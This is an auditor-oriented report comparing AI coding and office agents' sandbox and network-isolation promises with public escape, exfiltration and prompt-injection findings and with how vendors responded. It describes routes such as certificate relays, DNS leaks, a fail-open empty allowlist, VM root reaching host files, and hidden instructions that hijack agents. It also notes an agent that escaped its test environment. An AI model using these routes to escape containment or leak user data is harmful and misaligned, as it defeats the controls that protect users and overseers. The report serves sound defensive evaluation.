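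AIR published its finding on 12 October. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the weakness lay in how servers handle digital certificates, the files that computers use to prove their identity. In AIR's demonstration, an approved server that received a specially made certificate contacted a server under the attacker's control, and data travelled with the request. The sandbox itself never connected to the attacker's server.

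Commands still connected only to approved destinations, as promised, but data could leave anyway. Vercel can't easily argue that this falls outside its promise, because its challenge had listed data exfiltration separately. Tuttle had also named "a trusted package service turned into a relay" among the known ways around a sandbox, which is close to what AIR found. In Vercel's defence, a firewall has little control over what an approved server does after it receives a message.

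AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that the leak was very hard to patch and that Vercel had said it needed time because it didn't yet know how to fix it. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment, so this account of its response comes only from AIR. Hoffman also said AIR had found no sign of anyone exploiting the flaw but couldn't rule it out. A fair entry would be "reported by AIR; vendor's acknowledgement second-hand; no fix reported by 13 October 2026".

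Hoffman presents the finding as evidence that today's standard hardened sandboxes still have flaws, but AIR demonstrated it on one product. Smalley doesn't identify which approved servers behave this way. If only some do, a customer's exposure depends on which servers they have approved. A customer who denies all traffic has no approved server for an attacker to misuse, although Vercel describes that mode only as a way to "reduce the chance of data exfiltration".

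Vercel also reported that its chief technology officer had used an open-weight model without safeguards to attack the sandbox, and that the model did not escape. The activity Vercel describes, such as mapping the guest's kernel and writing a fuzzer, suggests that the model mostly tested the virtual machine, so the result is weak evidence about the network filter.

Approved services can also have bugs. GitLab (2026) reports that the agent in the Hugging Face incident escaped its test environment through a flaw in a package proxy on the sandbox's allowlist, and argues that any system running code behind such a list has the same structure. A vendor's promise about network access therefore depends partly on approved services being patched, including those run by other companies.

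### Keeping keys out of the sandbox

Because a list of allowed destinations can't guarantee that no data leaves, some vendors also try to keep the most valuable data out of the sandbox. Vercel's firewall can add a customer's access key to a request after it leaves the microVM, and only if it is going to the configured destination. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder and have its proxy replace it with the real key in outgoing requests. A hijacked command can then leak only the placeholder instead of the key, though it can still use the key at the approved site while the session lasts.

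This supports a narrower promise, "the command never sees the key", which an auditor can check separately. Claude Code's version requires an experimental option that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. Unless the user ties a key to particular hosts, the proxy will insert it in requests to any allowed host. On Macs, Claude Code blocks access to a credential file instead of showing a placeholder, so tools that need the file to log in stop working.

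The component that holds the real keys must also send them to the right place. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that let an agent kit the developer had approved send real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub keys to an attacker. Version 0.55.0 fixed the flaw. None of these measures protects the customer records in the invoice project, which the agent may need to read.

### The limits Anthropic and OpenAI document

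Anthropic documents exceptions to both the promise about data and the promise about approved destinations. The Claude Code proxy relies on the hostname the command supplies and doesn't look inside the encrypted connection, so Anthropic warns that a program might disguise a connection and reach a host outside the list. A researcher who demonstrated this would be confirming a stated limit, so the auditor should not count the finding as a newly broken promise.

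Users who need to inspect the content of traffic can run their own proxy that decrypts it. They are then responsible for all filtering of that traffic, because Claude Code's domain lists, network prompts and local-address check no longer apply to it. The experimental decryption option can't replace such a proxy because it doesn't filter content.

OpenAI focuses on a different weakness in its June 2026 guide to Codex. Computers look up a site's numeric address through the domain name system (DNS), and whoever controls a name controls the answer. The answer can change between the filter's check and the connection, so an approved name could lead to a machine on the user's private network. Codex makes what OpenAI calls a "best-effort" check and blocks names whose lookup fails, times out or returns a non-public address. OpenAI says this reduces the risk without eliminating it, because full protection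 would require making sure the connection uses the address Codex checked. It advises users who expect hostile name servers to add additional controls at a lower layer.

| Situation | Claude Code, October 2026 | Codex with its network filter on, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic is encrypted | Does not inspect it by default | Not stated |
| An approved name leads to the user's own machine | Usually blocks it, unless the user allows that address | Blocks it, unless the user allows local access |
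| An approved name leads to a company's private network | Allows it | Blocks it, unless the user allows private access |
| The address changes after the check | Not stated | Reduces the risk |

Each company discloses a weakness that the other doesn't discuss in its guide. OpenAI doesn't mention encrypted traffic, but that doesn't mean Codex inspects it, and an auditor who penalised only the documented limits would favour the vendor that disclosed less. The two products do differ in how they handle private networks. A company whose internal servers accept connections from anyone on the office network may prefer Codex's rule, while a developer who needs one of those servers will find Claude Code easier to set up.

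The Codex column applies only if the user has turned on both network access and the filter. Claude Code skips its local-address check when traffic goes through a company's own proxy, because that proxy does the lookup. Both conditions belong in the settings line of the claim record.

### When "no network" was incomplete

Companies build agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its code interpreter runs code that an agent writes, and one of its network modes is called Sandbox. BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, reported on 16 March that AWS had originally advertised this mode as providing "complete isolation", although code inside it could still make DNS lookups.

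A lookup sends a message outside the sandbox, so it can carry data out, and the reply can carry instructions back. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026), research for the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the same gap on 7 April. The two reports support each other, but an auditor should count the flaw only once.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that AWS at first defended the behaviour as intended, and that it changed the documentation to say that Sandbox mode gives limited external access and allows DNS lookups. A Japanese version of AWS's guide now describes Sandbox as an environment with restricted access to external networks. AWS also has an automated compliance rule, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, that fails any interpreter in Sandbox mode because the mode doesn't count as private.

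The promise of "complete isolation" was untrue, even though AWS may well have intended to allow lookups. AWS later corrected the wording, but that didn't help customers who had already chosen the mode because of the original promise.

AWS later changed the product too. In an update on 22 April, BeyondTrust wrote that AWS had taken further steps and that data could no longer leave through lookups. Gebala, who publishes a cloud-auditing tool, writes that AWS had already tightened the mode by the time Hadad's research appeared. Because AWS runs the service and the accounts give no version numbers, the auditor needs separate dated entries for the original promise, the revised wording and the changed behaviour. The original wording here comes from BeyondTrust, so an archived copy of AWS's own text would be much stronger evidence for the first entry.

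Anthropic's sandbox runtime had a different gap, catalogued as CVE-2025-66479. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, the runtime did not properly enforce its network limits if the policy listed no allowed domains. An empty list should block all connections, so the flaw affected what looked like the strictest setting. A tester who approved one site and checked that the runtime blocked all the others would have missed it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.0.16.

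Claude Code builds its sandbox on this runtime, and its list of allowed domains starts empty, so it may have had the same flaw. However, the advisory covers only the runtime, and Claude Code may have passed its list on in a form that avoided the problem. To find out, the auditor would have to identify the runtime version in each Claude Code release and test a release with an affected version, leaving the list empty.

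## Checking virtual machines and computer-use products

Anthropic built Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, around a virtual machine, which is a stronger boundary than the process sandboxes most coding agents use. Many Cowork users can't read shell commands, so Anthropic didn't want to depend on them to approve exceptions. It argued that such users need a boundary that is "absolute and always-on", which is far more than it promises for Claude Code's sandbox. Whether Cowork meets that standard depends on what Anthropic connected to the virtual machine and which parts of the agent run inside it.

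### Cowork's first design

Anthropic wrote that the virtual machine contained the user's chosen folder and a settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". Credentials stayed in the host's keychain, where the operating system stores passwords. Anthropic acknowledged that a hijacked Claude could still damage the files in the chosen folder.

The virtual machine also ran the agent loop, the program that sends the conversation to the model and carries out the action the model returns. As a result, no process on the host could exempt a command from the boundary.

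Anthropic describes six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork. Two work from outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they should hold even if the agent becomes root, the Linux administrator account. The other four depend on that kernel. An auditor should find out which group each security claim relies on, because protections that depend on the virtual machine's kernel may fail as soon as the agent gains root.

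### Moving the loop out

If the virtual machine failed to start, the first version of Cowork stopped working, and Claude couldn't help the user find the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the host but kept code execution in the virtual machine. It wrote that the change had "minimal security impact" because the virtual machine still controlled file and network access for the code Claude ran.

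Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, from October 2026, gives enough detail to test that statement for sessions on the user's own computer:

| Activity | First version | Local sessions, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and code Claude writes | Inside the virtual machine | Inside the virtual machine |
| Claude's own file tools | Inside the virtual machine | On the host, limited by the app's permission system |
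| Fetching web pages | Inside the virtual machine | On the host, limited by the app's permission system |
| Local MCP servers | Mostly inside the virtual machine | On the host, unless an administrator disables them |

Anthropic's reason holds for the first row, but the change to Claude's file tools was more than "minimal". In the first version, a mistake in the code that checks file paths could expose only what was connected to the virtual machine, whereas now it could expose any file the user can open. This risk is realistic because Cursor had a faulty path check of this kind, and Claude Code once followed a link out of the workspace.

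In Anthropic's favour, the code a model writes, which is the hardest part to predict, still runs in the virtual machine, and none of the public findings described below involved the relocated file tools. The fair entry is "supported for shell commands; too broad for Cowork as a whole".

The new design fails partly closed. When the virtual machine is unavailable, shell commands stop, but the file and web tools keep working.

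Anthropic separately moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. It said they had been hard to audit there, and that some had to run on the host anyway because they worked with other local programs. It now treats them like any other software a user installs. That is reasonable, but it means "Cowork runs in a virtual machine" is no longer an accurate summary.

An auditor can't determine which architecture a customer had from the date alone. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, organisations that had joined during the research preview were still awaiting migration from the older architecture in June 2026. The claim record should include the architecture as well as the version.

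### Armadin's finding on Windows

On 1 July 2026, the security company Armadin published an attack on Cowork for Windows. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that a program already running on the user's computer could run commands as root in Cowork's virtual machine and remove its network limits. Armadin confirmed the attack in Claude Desktop 1.9255.2.0. It had reported the problem on 20 March, and Anthropic replied four days later that the problem didn't qualify as a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

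The two companies use different threat models. Anthropic built the virtual machine to protect the host from a hijacked or misbehaving Claude. An attacker who is already running programs under the user's account can usually read the user's files and connect to the internet without Cowork, so the attack gives them little new access.

Armadin considers a company that has to detect malware on its employees' computers. Malware could hide well in a virtual machine that it can control, that has no network limits, and that security software can barely monitor, even if it gains no new access to the user's files. Armadin sells simulated attacks, so it benefits from drawing attention to such risks, but a security team has good reason to care about this one.

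The attack starts on the host and goes into the virtual machine, where Armadin escaped a smaller sandbox. The reported attack doesn't show Claude getting out to the host, so "full sandbox escape" is misleading. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) repeats SiliconANGLE's account, so it isn't a second confirmation.

Armadin's better argument rests on Anthropic's own documentation. In the June overview, Anthropic wrote that the virtual machine "enforces its own network egress filtering" and keeps the users of different sessions apart. It stated no exception for other programs on the host. Armadin's result contradicts both statements if they cover such programs, but neither if they cover only code that Claude runs. The auditor should record the two readings separately and note that Anthropic hadn't specified which it meant.

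Anthropic does fix some flaws that require an attacker on the host. NVD's *CVE-2026-44470 Detail* describes an earlier flaw in the same Windows service, fixed in version 1.3834.0, that could let an ordinary user gain the rights of SYSTEM, one of the most powerful accounts on a Windows computer. Anthropic's two decisions are consistent because that attacker gained new rights on the host, whereas Armadin's attacker gained them only inside the virtual machine.

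A third finding also assumes an attacker on the host. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, Claude Desktop for Mac started its virtual machine without checking whether someone had altered the contents of the machine's disk. Researchers confirmed this in versions 1.1348.0 to 1.2278.0. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) says the group reported the flaw to Anthropic on 3 May, received no response and published on 23 June.

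AHA! can issue CVEs itself, so this CVE doesn't mean Anthropic accepted the report. Armadin's finding has no CVE in the published accounts, although both attacks start from much the same position.

### The finding on Mac files

On 23 July, security researchers at Accomplish AI described a problem that is more serious because the attack began with Claude. They connected one folder to a new Cowork session on a Mac and sent a short message. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the agent read and changed files far outside that folder, with no permission prompt. The files it could reach included SSH keys and cloud credentials.

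Two weaknesses combined to allow this. A flaw in the Linux kernel let the agent become root inside the virtual machine, and the machine had a writable connection to the Mac's files that was meant for root alone.

A virtual machine should be good at containing a flaw in its kernel, and nothing suggests that the hypervisor failed. But Anthropic had given the virtual machine access to far more of the Mac than the user had chosen, and relied on the virtual machine's kernel to keep Claude out of the rest. Codex and Cursor had a similar problem, because their sandboxing mechanisms were sound but were given the wrong folder.

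The promise at issue could be restated like this:

> In a local Cowork session on a Mac, code that Claude runs cannot read files outside the connected folders, even if it becomes root inside the virtual machine.

The finding refutes that statement for the version Accomplish AI tested, which The Next Web doesn't identify. It also casts doubt on Anthropic's claim that "nothing else on the host is visible". Anthropic made that claim about the first version, so the auditor would need to find out whether that version had the same connection.

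Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, according to The Next Web, which cites The Hacker News. Anthropic's objection to Armadin's report doesn't apply here, because the attacker needed no program on the host and Anthropic had designed Cowork to withstand a hijacked Claude inside the virtual machine.

The next version ran in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem for anyone who accepts the default, so the description "partially mitigated" in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) is fair. The Next Web writes that about 500,000 Mac users were exposed "before the issue was addressed", but later in the same article says that people who run Cowork locally remain exposed. The 500,000 figure is Accomplish AI's own estimate.

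It isn't clear that Anthropic changed the default because of the flaw. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* presented the change as a convenience that lets work continue after the user's computer shuts down. An auditor should record that the cloud default avoids the flaw, without describing it as a fix.

Since 6 October 2026, new Cowork tasks on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run in the cloud, with no setting to change this, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Only older tasks on those plans and existing company deployments still run locally. For these, the auditor should ask Anthropic whether the virtual machine is still connected to the whole disk.

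| Finding | Attacker starts | Attacker gains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armadin, Windows | On the host | Root in the virtual machine, with no network limits | Anthropic: not a security issue |
| CVE-2026-44470, Windows | On the host | Potentially, higher rights on the host | Fixed in 1.3834.0 |
| CVE-2026-7574, Mac | On the host | Lasting control of the virtual machine and access to connected folders | No vendor response by 23 June |
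| Accomplish AI, Mac | Inside the virtual machine | The user's files across the Mac | No direct fix reported; the cloud default avoids it |

### What a security team can see

Cowork's virtual machine hides activity inside it from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which many companies run to watch for attacks on their computers. Anthropic tells administrators that EDR can't observe cloud sessions either, because those don't run on the customer's computers.

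Moving the loop to the host may have restored some visibility in local sessions, since Claude's own file tools now run where EDR can watch them. EDR still can't see the commands and code that Claude runs.

In June 2026, Anthropic's audit logs, data exports and Compliance API, a service through which companies retrieve records of their employees' use, did not include Cowork activity. The Compliance API included it by October, so a critic who cites the missing records should give the date. In both months, administrators could also collect events through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for exporting logs.

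Like Codex's session records, Anthropic's logs come from the product under examination. That matters most in a case like Armadin's, where a program other than Claude sends commands to the virtual machine. A security team should ask Anthropic whether the logs would include those commands.

Logs can also lack a detail that investigators need. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, a security company's examination of a local version, found detailed records of the agent's actions on the user's computer. But when a user could send tasks from either a phone or the desktop, the logs didn't show which device a command had come from, so they wouldn't have helped to establish that someone else had used the phone to send a command.

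### Agents that use a screen or browser

Claude has also been able to operate a user's desktop directly since March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). It takes screenshots, clicks and types when it has no more direct way to do a task. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* is unusually clear that computer use "has no sandbox between Claude and your applications."

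Anthropic relies on other protections instead. Claude asks before using each application. Some, such as trading platforms, are blocked by default, and users can block others. Anthropic also scans for signs of prompt injection. Yet Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that computer use works "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools". The two guides seem to disagree, but they probably describe different checks, since a user who approves an application once doesn't necessarily approve what Claude does in it.

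Permission to use one application can also have effects in another. In Anthropic's example, Claude clicks a link in an email program, and the link may open Chrome even if the user never let Claude use Chrome. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude but can't stop the link from opening.

Anthropic's *Get started with Cowork* says that Cowork on the desktop opens websites in a browser built into Anthropic's app by default, or in the user's own Chrome. Pluto Security found that Chrome ran outside the virtual machine and its network controls, with the user's real cookies, the small files that keep someone signed in to a site. Claude's tabs were in a separate group but shared those cookies with the user's other tabs.

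Other vendors put the boundary in different places. The entries below for OpenAI, Google and Microsoft come from their 2025 announcements and documentation, so an auditor should check them against the vendors' latest pages before judging a current version.

| Product | Where the agent acts | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic computer use, 2026 | The user's desktop | No sandbox; permission for each application |
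| OpenAI ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | A virtual computer that OpenAI runs | The agent works on its own computer instead of the user's |
| OpenAI Atlas, agent mode, October 2025 | The user's browser | Cannot run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other applications |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, October 2025 | Wherever the developer runs it | Google advises a sandboxed virtual machine, a container or a restricted browser profile |
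| Microsoft agent workspace for Windows, November 2025 | A separate Windows session with its own account | Limited access to the user's folders; off by default |

OpenAI's limits for Atlas are the easiest to test, because a single downloaded file would contradict one of them. Google's entry is advice to developers, so if a developer ignores it and the agent does damage, Google hasn't broken a promise. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly advises companies that build agents on its platform to isolate workloads, restrict the network and keep their main keys outside the environment. It warns that code the agent writes can read the one key that has to be inside.

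Microsoft's separate session is, at least on paper, a stronger boundary than Anthropic's per-application permissions because the agent doesn't share the user's desktop. The session limits what a hijacked agent can reach, but it doesn't make the agent harder to hijack. Microsoft itself warned in 2025 that hidden instructions in documents or on screen could override the user's request.

The most useful public finding on Atlas came from OpenAI, which in December 2025 described an attack that its automated tester had discovered. A malicious email in the user's inbox contained hidden instructions, and when the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's boss instead. OpenAI said it had since strengthened the agent against such attacks. Sending the letter didn't require a download, an extension or another application, so the attack could have succeeded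 without breaking any limit in the table.

### Accounts the user has signed in to

A sandbox has little control over what a website does at the agent's request. Suppose the developer from the invoice example asks a browser agent to check a payment in the company's accounting service, and an invoice contains hidden instructions to change a supplier's bank details. If the agent follows them, it is acting on an approved site, in an account the developer has signed in to. The service receives what looks like an ordinary request from the developer, and no file on the computer changes.

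Running the agent in a cloud browser on the vendor's servers protects the files on the user's laptop. But once the user signs in to the accounting service in that browser, the agent can still change the bank details.

Anthropic says that in Cowork's cloud sessions, the authorisation tokens for connectors (links to services such as Gmail or Slack) never enter the sandbox. Even without the tokens, a hijacked agent may be able to read or send messages through a connector, with whatever permissions the user has granted.

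The most helpful limits are in the account itself. A user can stay signed out (Atlas offered a mode for this in 2025) or give the agent a separate account that can view payments but not change them. A service can also require a person to confirm sensitive changes, preferably on a device the agent doesn't control. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in either browser for tasks that involve sensitive information. That is sensible, but it rules out much of the office work people might want such an agent to do.

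### What outsiders can't inspect

Pluto Security could inspect the local version of Anthropic's Cowork closely because it was installed on the researchers' own computer. They opened the virtual machine's disk, read its settings and examined its network traffic. They found, for example, that the machine had no firewall rules of its own and that its main background service ran as root with several protections turned off. Both findings show how much security depended on the outer boundary, though neither is a flaw in itself, since other layers filtered the network.

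The app's version number didn't fully identify what Pluto Security had tested. Pluto counted 174 settings that Anthropic could change from its servers, and saw computer use switch on during the research without an app update. An auditor of such a product should record the date and time of each test as well as the version.

In a cloud session, outsiders can't open the disk or read the settings of the systems around it. Anthropic makes detailed promises about these sessions, but a customer can check only some of them:

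| Anthropic's promise for cloud sessions | What a customer can check |
|---|---|
| The sandbox cannot reach private addresses | Whether a harmless connection to a test server on the customer's own network fails |
| Only approved destinations are reachable | Whether connections to the customer's own unapproved server fail |
| Sessions don't share state | Whether a file from one session appears in the customer's next one |
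| Anthropic destroys each sandbox when the session ends | Almost nothing |
| The sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass the network proxy | Whether ordinary settings changes have any effect, but not how the proxy is built |
| Organisations' data is separate | Only whether the customer's own accounts are separate from one another |

Anthropic says the cloud proxy runs outside the sandbox, unlike the check it added after the Cowork file-upload case. Outsiders can't verify the proxy's location, although Pluto Security could trace the local version's traffic.

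Moving to the cloud avoids the Mac flaw and keeps Claude's code off the user's computer, but it also deprives auditors of the disk and configuration files that made independent research possible.

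## Judging the vendor's response and writing a verdict

After comparing a vendor's promise with the public findings, an auditor still has to judge whether the promise was true and how well the vendor handled the report. These judgments belong on separate lines of the record, because a good response doesn't make a false promise true. Anthropic fixed one flaw in Claude Code's network limits before an outside researcher reported it, but the researcher says Anthropic never told users. Cursor rejected the report of the two flaws known as DuneSlide, then fixed both within six weeks of receiving it.

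### Five kinds of response

A vendor may fix a flaw and publish an advisory, fix it without one, document the risk instead of fixing it, decline the report as outside its threat model, or decline the report and later accept it.

| Case | Response | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, wrong writable folder | Fixed with a public advisory | OpenAI fixed it in 0.39.0 |
| Claude Code, link flaw | Fixed with a public advisory | Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.64 |
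| Claude Code, allowlist bypass | Fixed without one | Anthropic gives 2.1.88 as the fixed version; no CVE or release note, according to the researcher |
| Claude Cowork, files sent through Anthropic's API | Fixed without one | Anthropic described the case in an engineering post, without versions or dates |
| Antigravity, built-in search tool | Fixed without one | Google fixed it and paid a bounty |
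| Antigravity, known issues of November 2025 | Documented instead of fixed | Google listed them while it worked on fixes |
| Gemini CLI, Docker | Documented instead of fixed | Google's team called the risk documented |
| Claude Cowork on Windows | Declined as outside the threat model | Anthropic replied that the attacker must already run code on the host |
| Cursor, DuneSlide | Declined and later accepted | Cursor fixed both flaws in 3.0 and published advisories |
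| Cursor, program planted in a project | Declined and later accepted | Cursor announced a fix in August 2026 |
| Claude's chat product, data sent through Anthropic's API | Declined and later accepted | Anthropic accepted the report as in scope; fix not stated |

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports the allowlist bypass found by Aonan Guan, a vulnerability researcher, in which Claude Code's network filter could approve a host the user had not allowed. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team had found and fixed the flaw before Guan reported it, but that does not explain why the company did not tell users.

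The entry for Antigravity's search tool is less certain. Pillar's timeline mentions no advisory from Google, but Google could have published one elsewhere.

In July, Google accepted both Antigravity findings as valid but, according to press reports that month, had patched neither. This response fits none of the five descriptions, so the auditor should record both findings as "accepted, no fix known". Each entry also needs a date, because vendors change their responses. AWS, for example, first defended the lookups from its sandbox and later stopped data from leaving through them.

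### How Cursor handled DuneSlide

*DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) gives a timeline from Cato AI Labs, which found the two flaws. Cato reported them on 19 February, and Cursor rejected the reports four days later. According to Ravia, Cursor rejected them because its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers, even standard ones such as the official connection to Linear, a project-tracking service. On 26 February, Cato took the reports directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened them.

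Cursor 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed both flaws. Cursor told Cato about the working-directory fix the day before the release, but did not confirm the fix to the path check until 1 June.

Cursor's reported reason didn't cover the whole problem. Ravia writes that hostile instructions could also arrive in a web search result, so even a user with no MCP servers was at risk.

### Judging a refusal

Vendors can reasonably exclude some attacks, since no sandbox protects against everything. The auditor can judge an exclusion by asking whether the vendor published it before the report arrived, whether it fits the public claim, and whether an ordinary customer would expect it.

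Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, last revised on 20 May 2026, is a useful model. It defines a security boundary as a separation between code and data with different levels of trust, and states a goal for each boundary. For the AppContainer sandbox, the goal is that a sandboxed process cannot access or tamper with anything outside the sandbox except as its stated capabilities allow. If a reported flaw violates the goal of a boundary or security feature and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance for supported versions.

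Microsoft separately lists "defense-in-depth" features, which make attacks harder but have known limits. By default, it doesn't issue security updates for bypasses of these features, though it may fix them in a later version. Customers could hardly guess which protections are on the list without seeing it. For example, AppLocker and Windows Defender Application Control both stop unauthorised programs from running, but Microsoft intends to issue security updates only for flaws in Application Control.

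Microsoft also names components that people often mistake for boundaries, such as Windows Server containers, which share the host's kernel. Its revision history shows when Microsoft added each exclusion, so an outsider can check whether it came before a particular report.

Microsoft treats something as a boundary only if it has named it as one, so a vendor that copied this approach could avoid most criticism by keeping its list short. A published exclusion can also surprise customers. User Account Control is meant to prevent system-wide changes without an administrator's consent, yet Microsoft doesn't promise to fix ways to bypass it.

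#### Exclusions published too late

Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that Google began publishing a list of known issues only after researchers had started reporting them. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes the blog, had reported several of the same problems in May 2025 to Windsurf, the editor whose code Google had licensed. Willison (2025) notes that Google would not pay bounties for the listed issues but was working to fix them.

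Google can't fairly use that list to dismiss the reports that prompted it. The list applies to later reports, but with a condition. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (NDevTK, 2026), a collection of bug reports, quotes Google as inviting reports about Antigravity when automatic execution of terminal commands is off. NDevTK argues that this condition covers Secure Mode. If so, Google had asked for reports like the one about the task file, in which the attack worked with Secure Mode on.

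#### Exclusions that don't fit the claim

In October 2025, Claude's chat product could run code with network access, which was set to "Package managers only" by default. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how hidden instructions could make Claude send a user's chat data to an attacker through Anthropic's API, which was on the permitted list. Rehberger reported this on 25 October, and the report was closed within an hour as an out-of-scope model safety issue.

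Anthropic had some basis for that answer. It cited a published policy, and it had already warned in its documentation that Claude could be tricked into sending information to third parties. But the setting's name suggested less access than the list allowed, and a general warning elsewhere doesn't correct a misleading name. After Rehberger published the finding, Anthropic confirmed on 30 October that such reports were in scope and blamed a "process hiccup".

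A vendor can accept a report without fixing the flaw. The Cowork leak that InfoQ (2026) describes used much the same route, so the auditor should look for evidence of a fix in each product.

Cursor's rejection of DuneSlide also fits its public claims poorly. In an October 2025 copy of its security page, Cursor required approval for MCP connections and, by default, for each MCP tool call, but it did not exclude attacks arriving through an approved server. It promised that sandboxed commands could not write "anywhere else" and made no exception based on the source of the instructions. However, the same page stated that Cursor did not consider its command allowlist "to be a security control", so a researcher who later bypassed the allowlist would have confirmed a stated limit.

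#### What an ordinary customer would expect

Cursor's rejection of Mindgard's report about a planted program is harder to judge. Before the report, Cursor had advised people on its October 2025 page to open untrusted repositories in another tool, such as a basic text editor, and had disclosed that Workspace Trust was off by default. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) adds that the flaw affected only Windows, and only projects containing a malicious program with one exact name. The name requirement offers little protection, because the attacker chooses what to call the program.

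Mindgard notes that several git tools, including GitPython and Git LFS, have fixed variants of the same weakness, which is good evidence that developers expect the toolmaker to deal with it. In untrusted projects, the safeguard Cursor recommends also disables the AI features, which are the main reason to use Cursor. A fair verdict is that Cursor had partly disclosed the risk, but most customers would not expect opening a folder to run a program.

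Cursor's stated exclusion was also very broad. It made customers responsible for the "external content" and MCP servers they introduce, and a spokesperson gave the same reasoning in The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*. Taken literally, the exclusion would cover most prompt injections, including DuneSlide, which Cursor had already fixed. Cursor qualified it with "generally", so an auditor can't predict which reports Cursor will accept.

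Anthropic's rejection of Armadin's report is easier to defend on this question, because few individual customers would expect Cowork to protect a computer where an attacker is already running programs.

#### Bounty decisions

Whether a report earns a bounty doesn't show whether customers are safe. Microsoft pays bounties for flaws in some features even though it doesn't promise to fix those flaws. OpenAI has a Safety Bug Bounty for agent problems, including prompt injection and data theft, that may not qualify for its security programme. Its staff can move reports between the two, so an auditor should check whether the other programme took a report before writing that OpenAI declined it.

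### Counting the days

| Case | Reported | Fixed | First public account | Report to fix | Report to public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity, built-in search tool | 7 January 2026 | 28 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 52 days | 103 days |
| Cursor, DuneSlide | 19 February 2026 | 2 April 2026 | 25 June 2026 | 42 days | 126 days |
| Cursor, planted program | 15 December 2025 | Announced August 2026 | 14 July 2026 | At most 259 days | 211 days |

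CyberScoop, citing Pillar's timeline, dates the report of the Antigravity flaw to 6 January, which would make the delays 53 and 104 days. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) gives 7 January. The table uses 7 January because that date comes from the company that sent the report.

Cato published its account of DuneSlide on 1 July, 132 days after reporting the flaws. But NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail* gives a publication date of 25 June, as does the CVE record for the other flaw, so the public could have learned of both flaws six days before Cato's post.

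The report date for the planted program comes from It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*. Cursor dated its announcement of the fix only "August 2026", so the exact delay can't be calculated. The delay is 259 days if Cursor released the fix on the last day of that month.

A vendor may find a flaw before a researcher reports it, so the report date is not always the right starting point for measuring how quickly the vendor fixed it. Anthropic says it shipped the fix for the allowlist bypass on 31 March, three days before Guan reported the flaw on 3 April. To measure Anthropic's speed, an auditor would need the date its own team found the flaw, which the published account doesn't give.

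How long users were exposed is a separate measure. Guan says the flaw had been present since 20 October 2025, and by that date users were exposed for 162 days before Anthropic's fix. Guan gives 2.1.90 as the first fixed version, while Anthropic gives 2.1.88. The auditor should record both until someone tests the versions between them.

### Slow fixes and late notices

A slow fix leaves every user exposed, even those who update promptly, while a late notice mainly harms people who haven't updated, because they don't know they have a reason to. Cursor's fix for DuneSlide was available 84 days before the CVE entries appeared. The fix came in version 3.0, a major release, so a company that delays major upgrades could have stayed on 2.x all that time without knowing that the sandbox had a serious flaw.

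A late notice also harms people who have updated, since an update can't recover a stolen key or undo a change to a start-up file. They need to know which versions were affected and for how long, so they can check their logs and replace any keys that may have leaked. In an advisory for an earlier Claude Code flaw, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), Anthropic wrote that users with automatic updates had already received the fix. This reassured those users about future attacks, but not about any that happened before the update.

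Guan makes a similar complaint about CVE-2025-66479, the flaw triggered by an empty list of allowed domains. Guan says it affected Claude Code users for 37 days, until 26 November 2025, but Anthropic issued the CVE only for its sandbox runtime, a library most of those users wouldn't recognise. SecurityWeek also describes it as a Claude Code flaw, which makes it more likely that the problem reached Claude Code, but doesn't report that Anthropic confirmed this.

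Attackers can also use a security notice to find the flaw, which could justify a vendor waiting a few weeks for users to update, but not staying silent indefinitely. OpenAI fixed the Codex git-command flaw in February 2026, and Cohen and colleagues still listed it as awaiting a CVE on 20 July.

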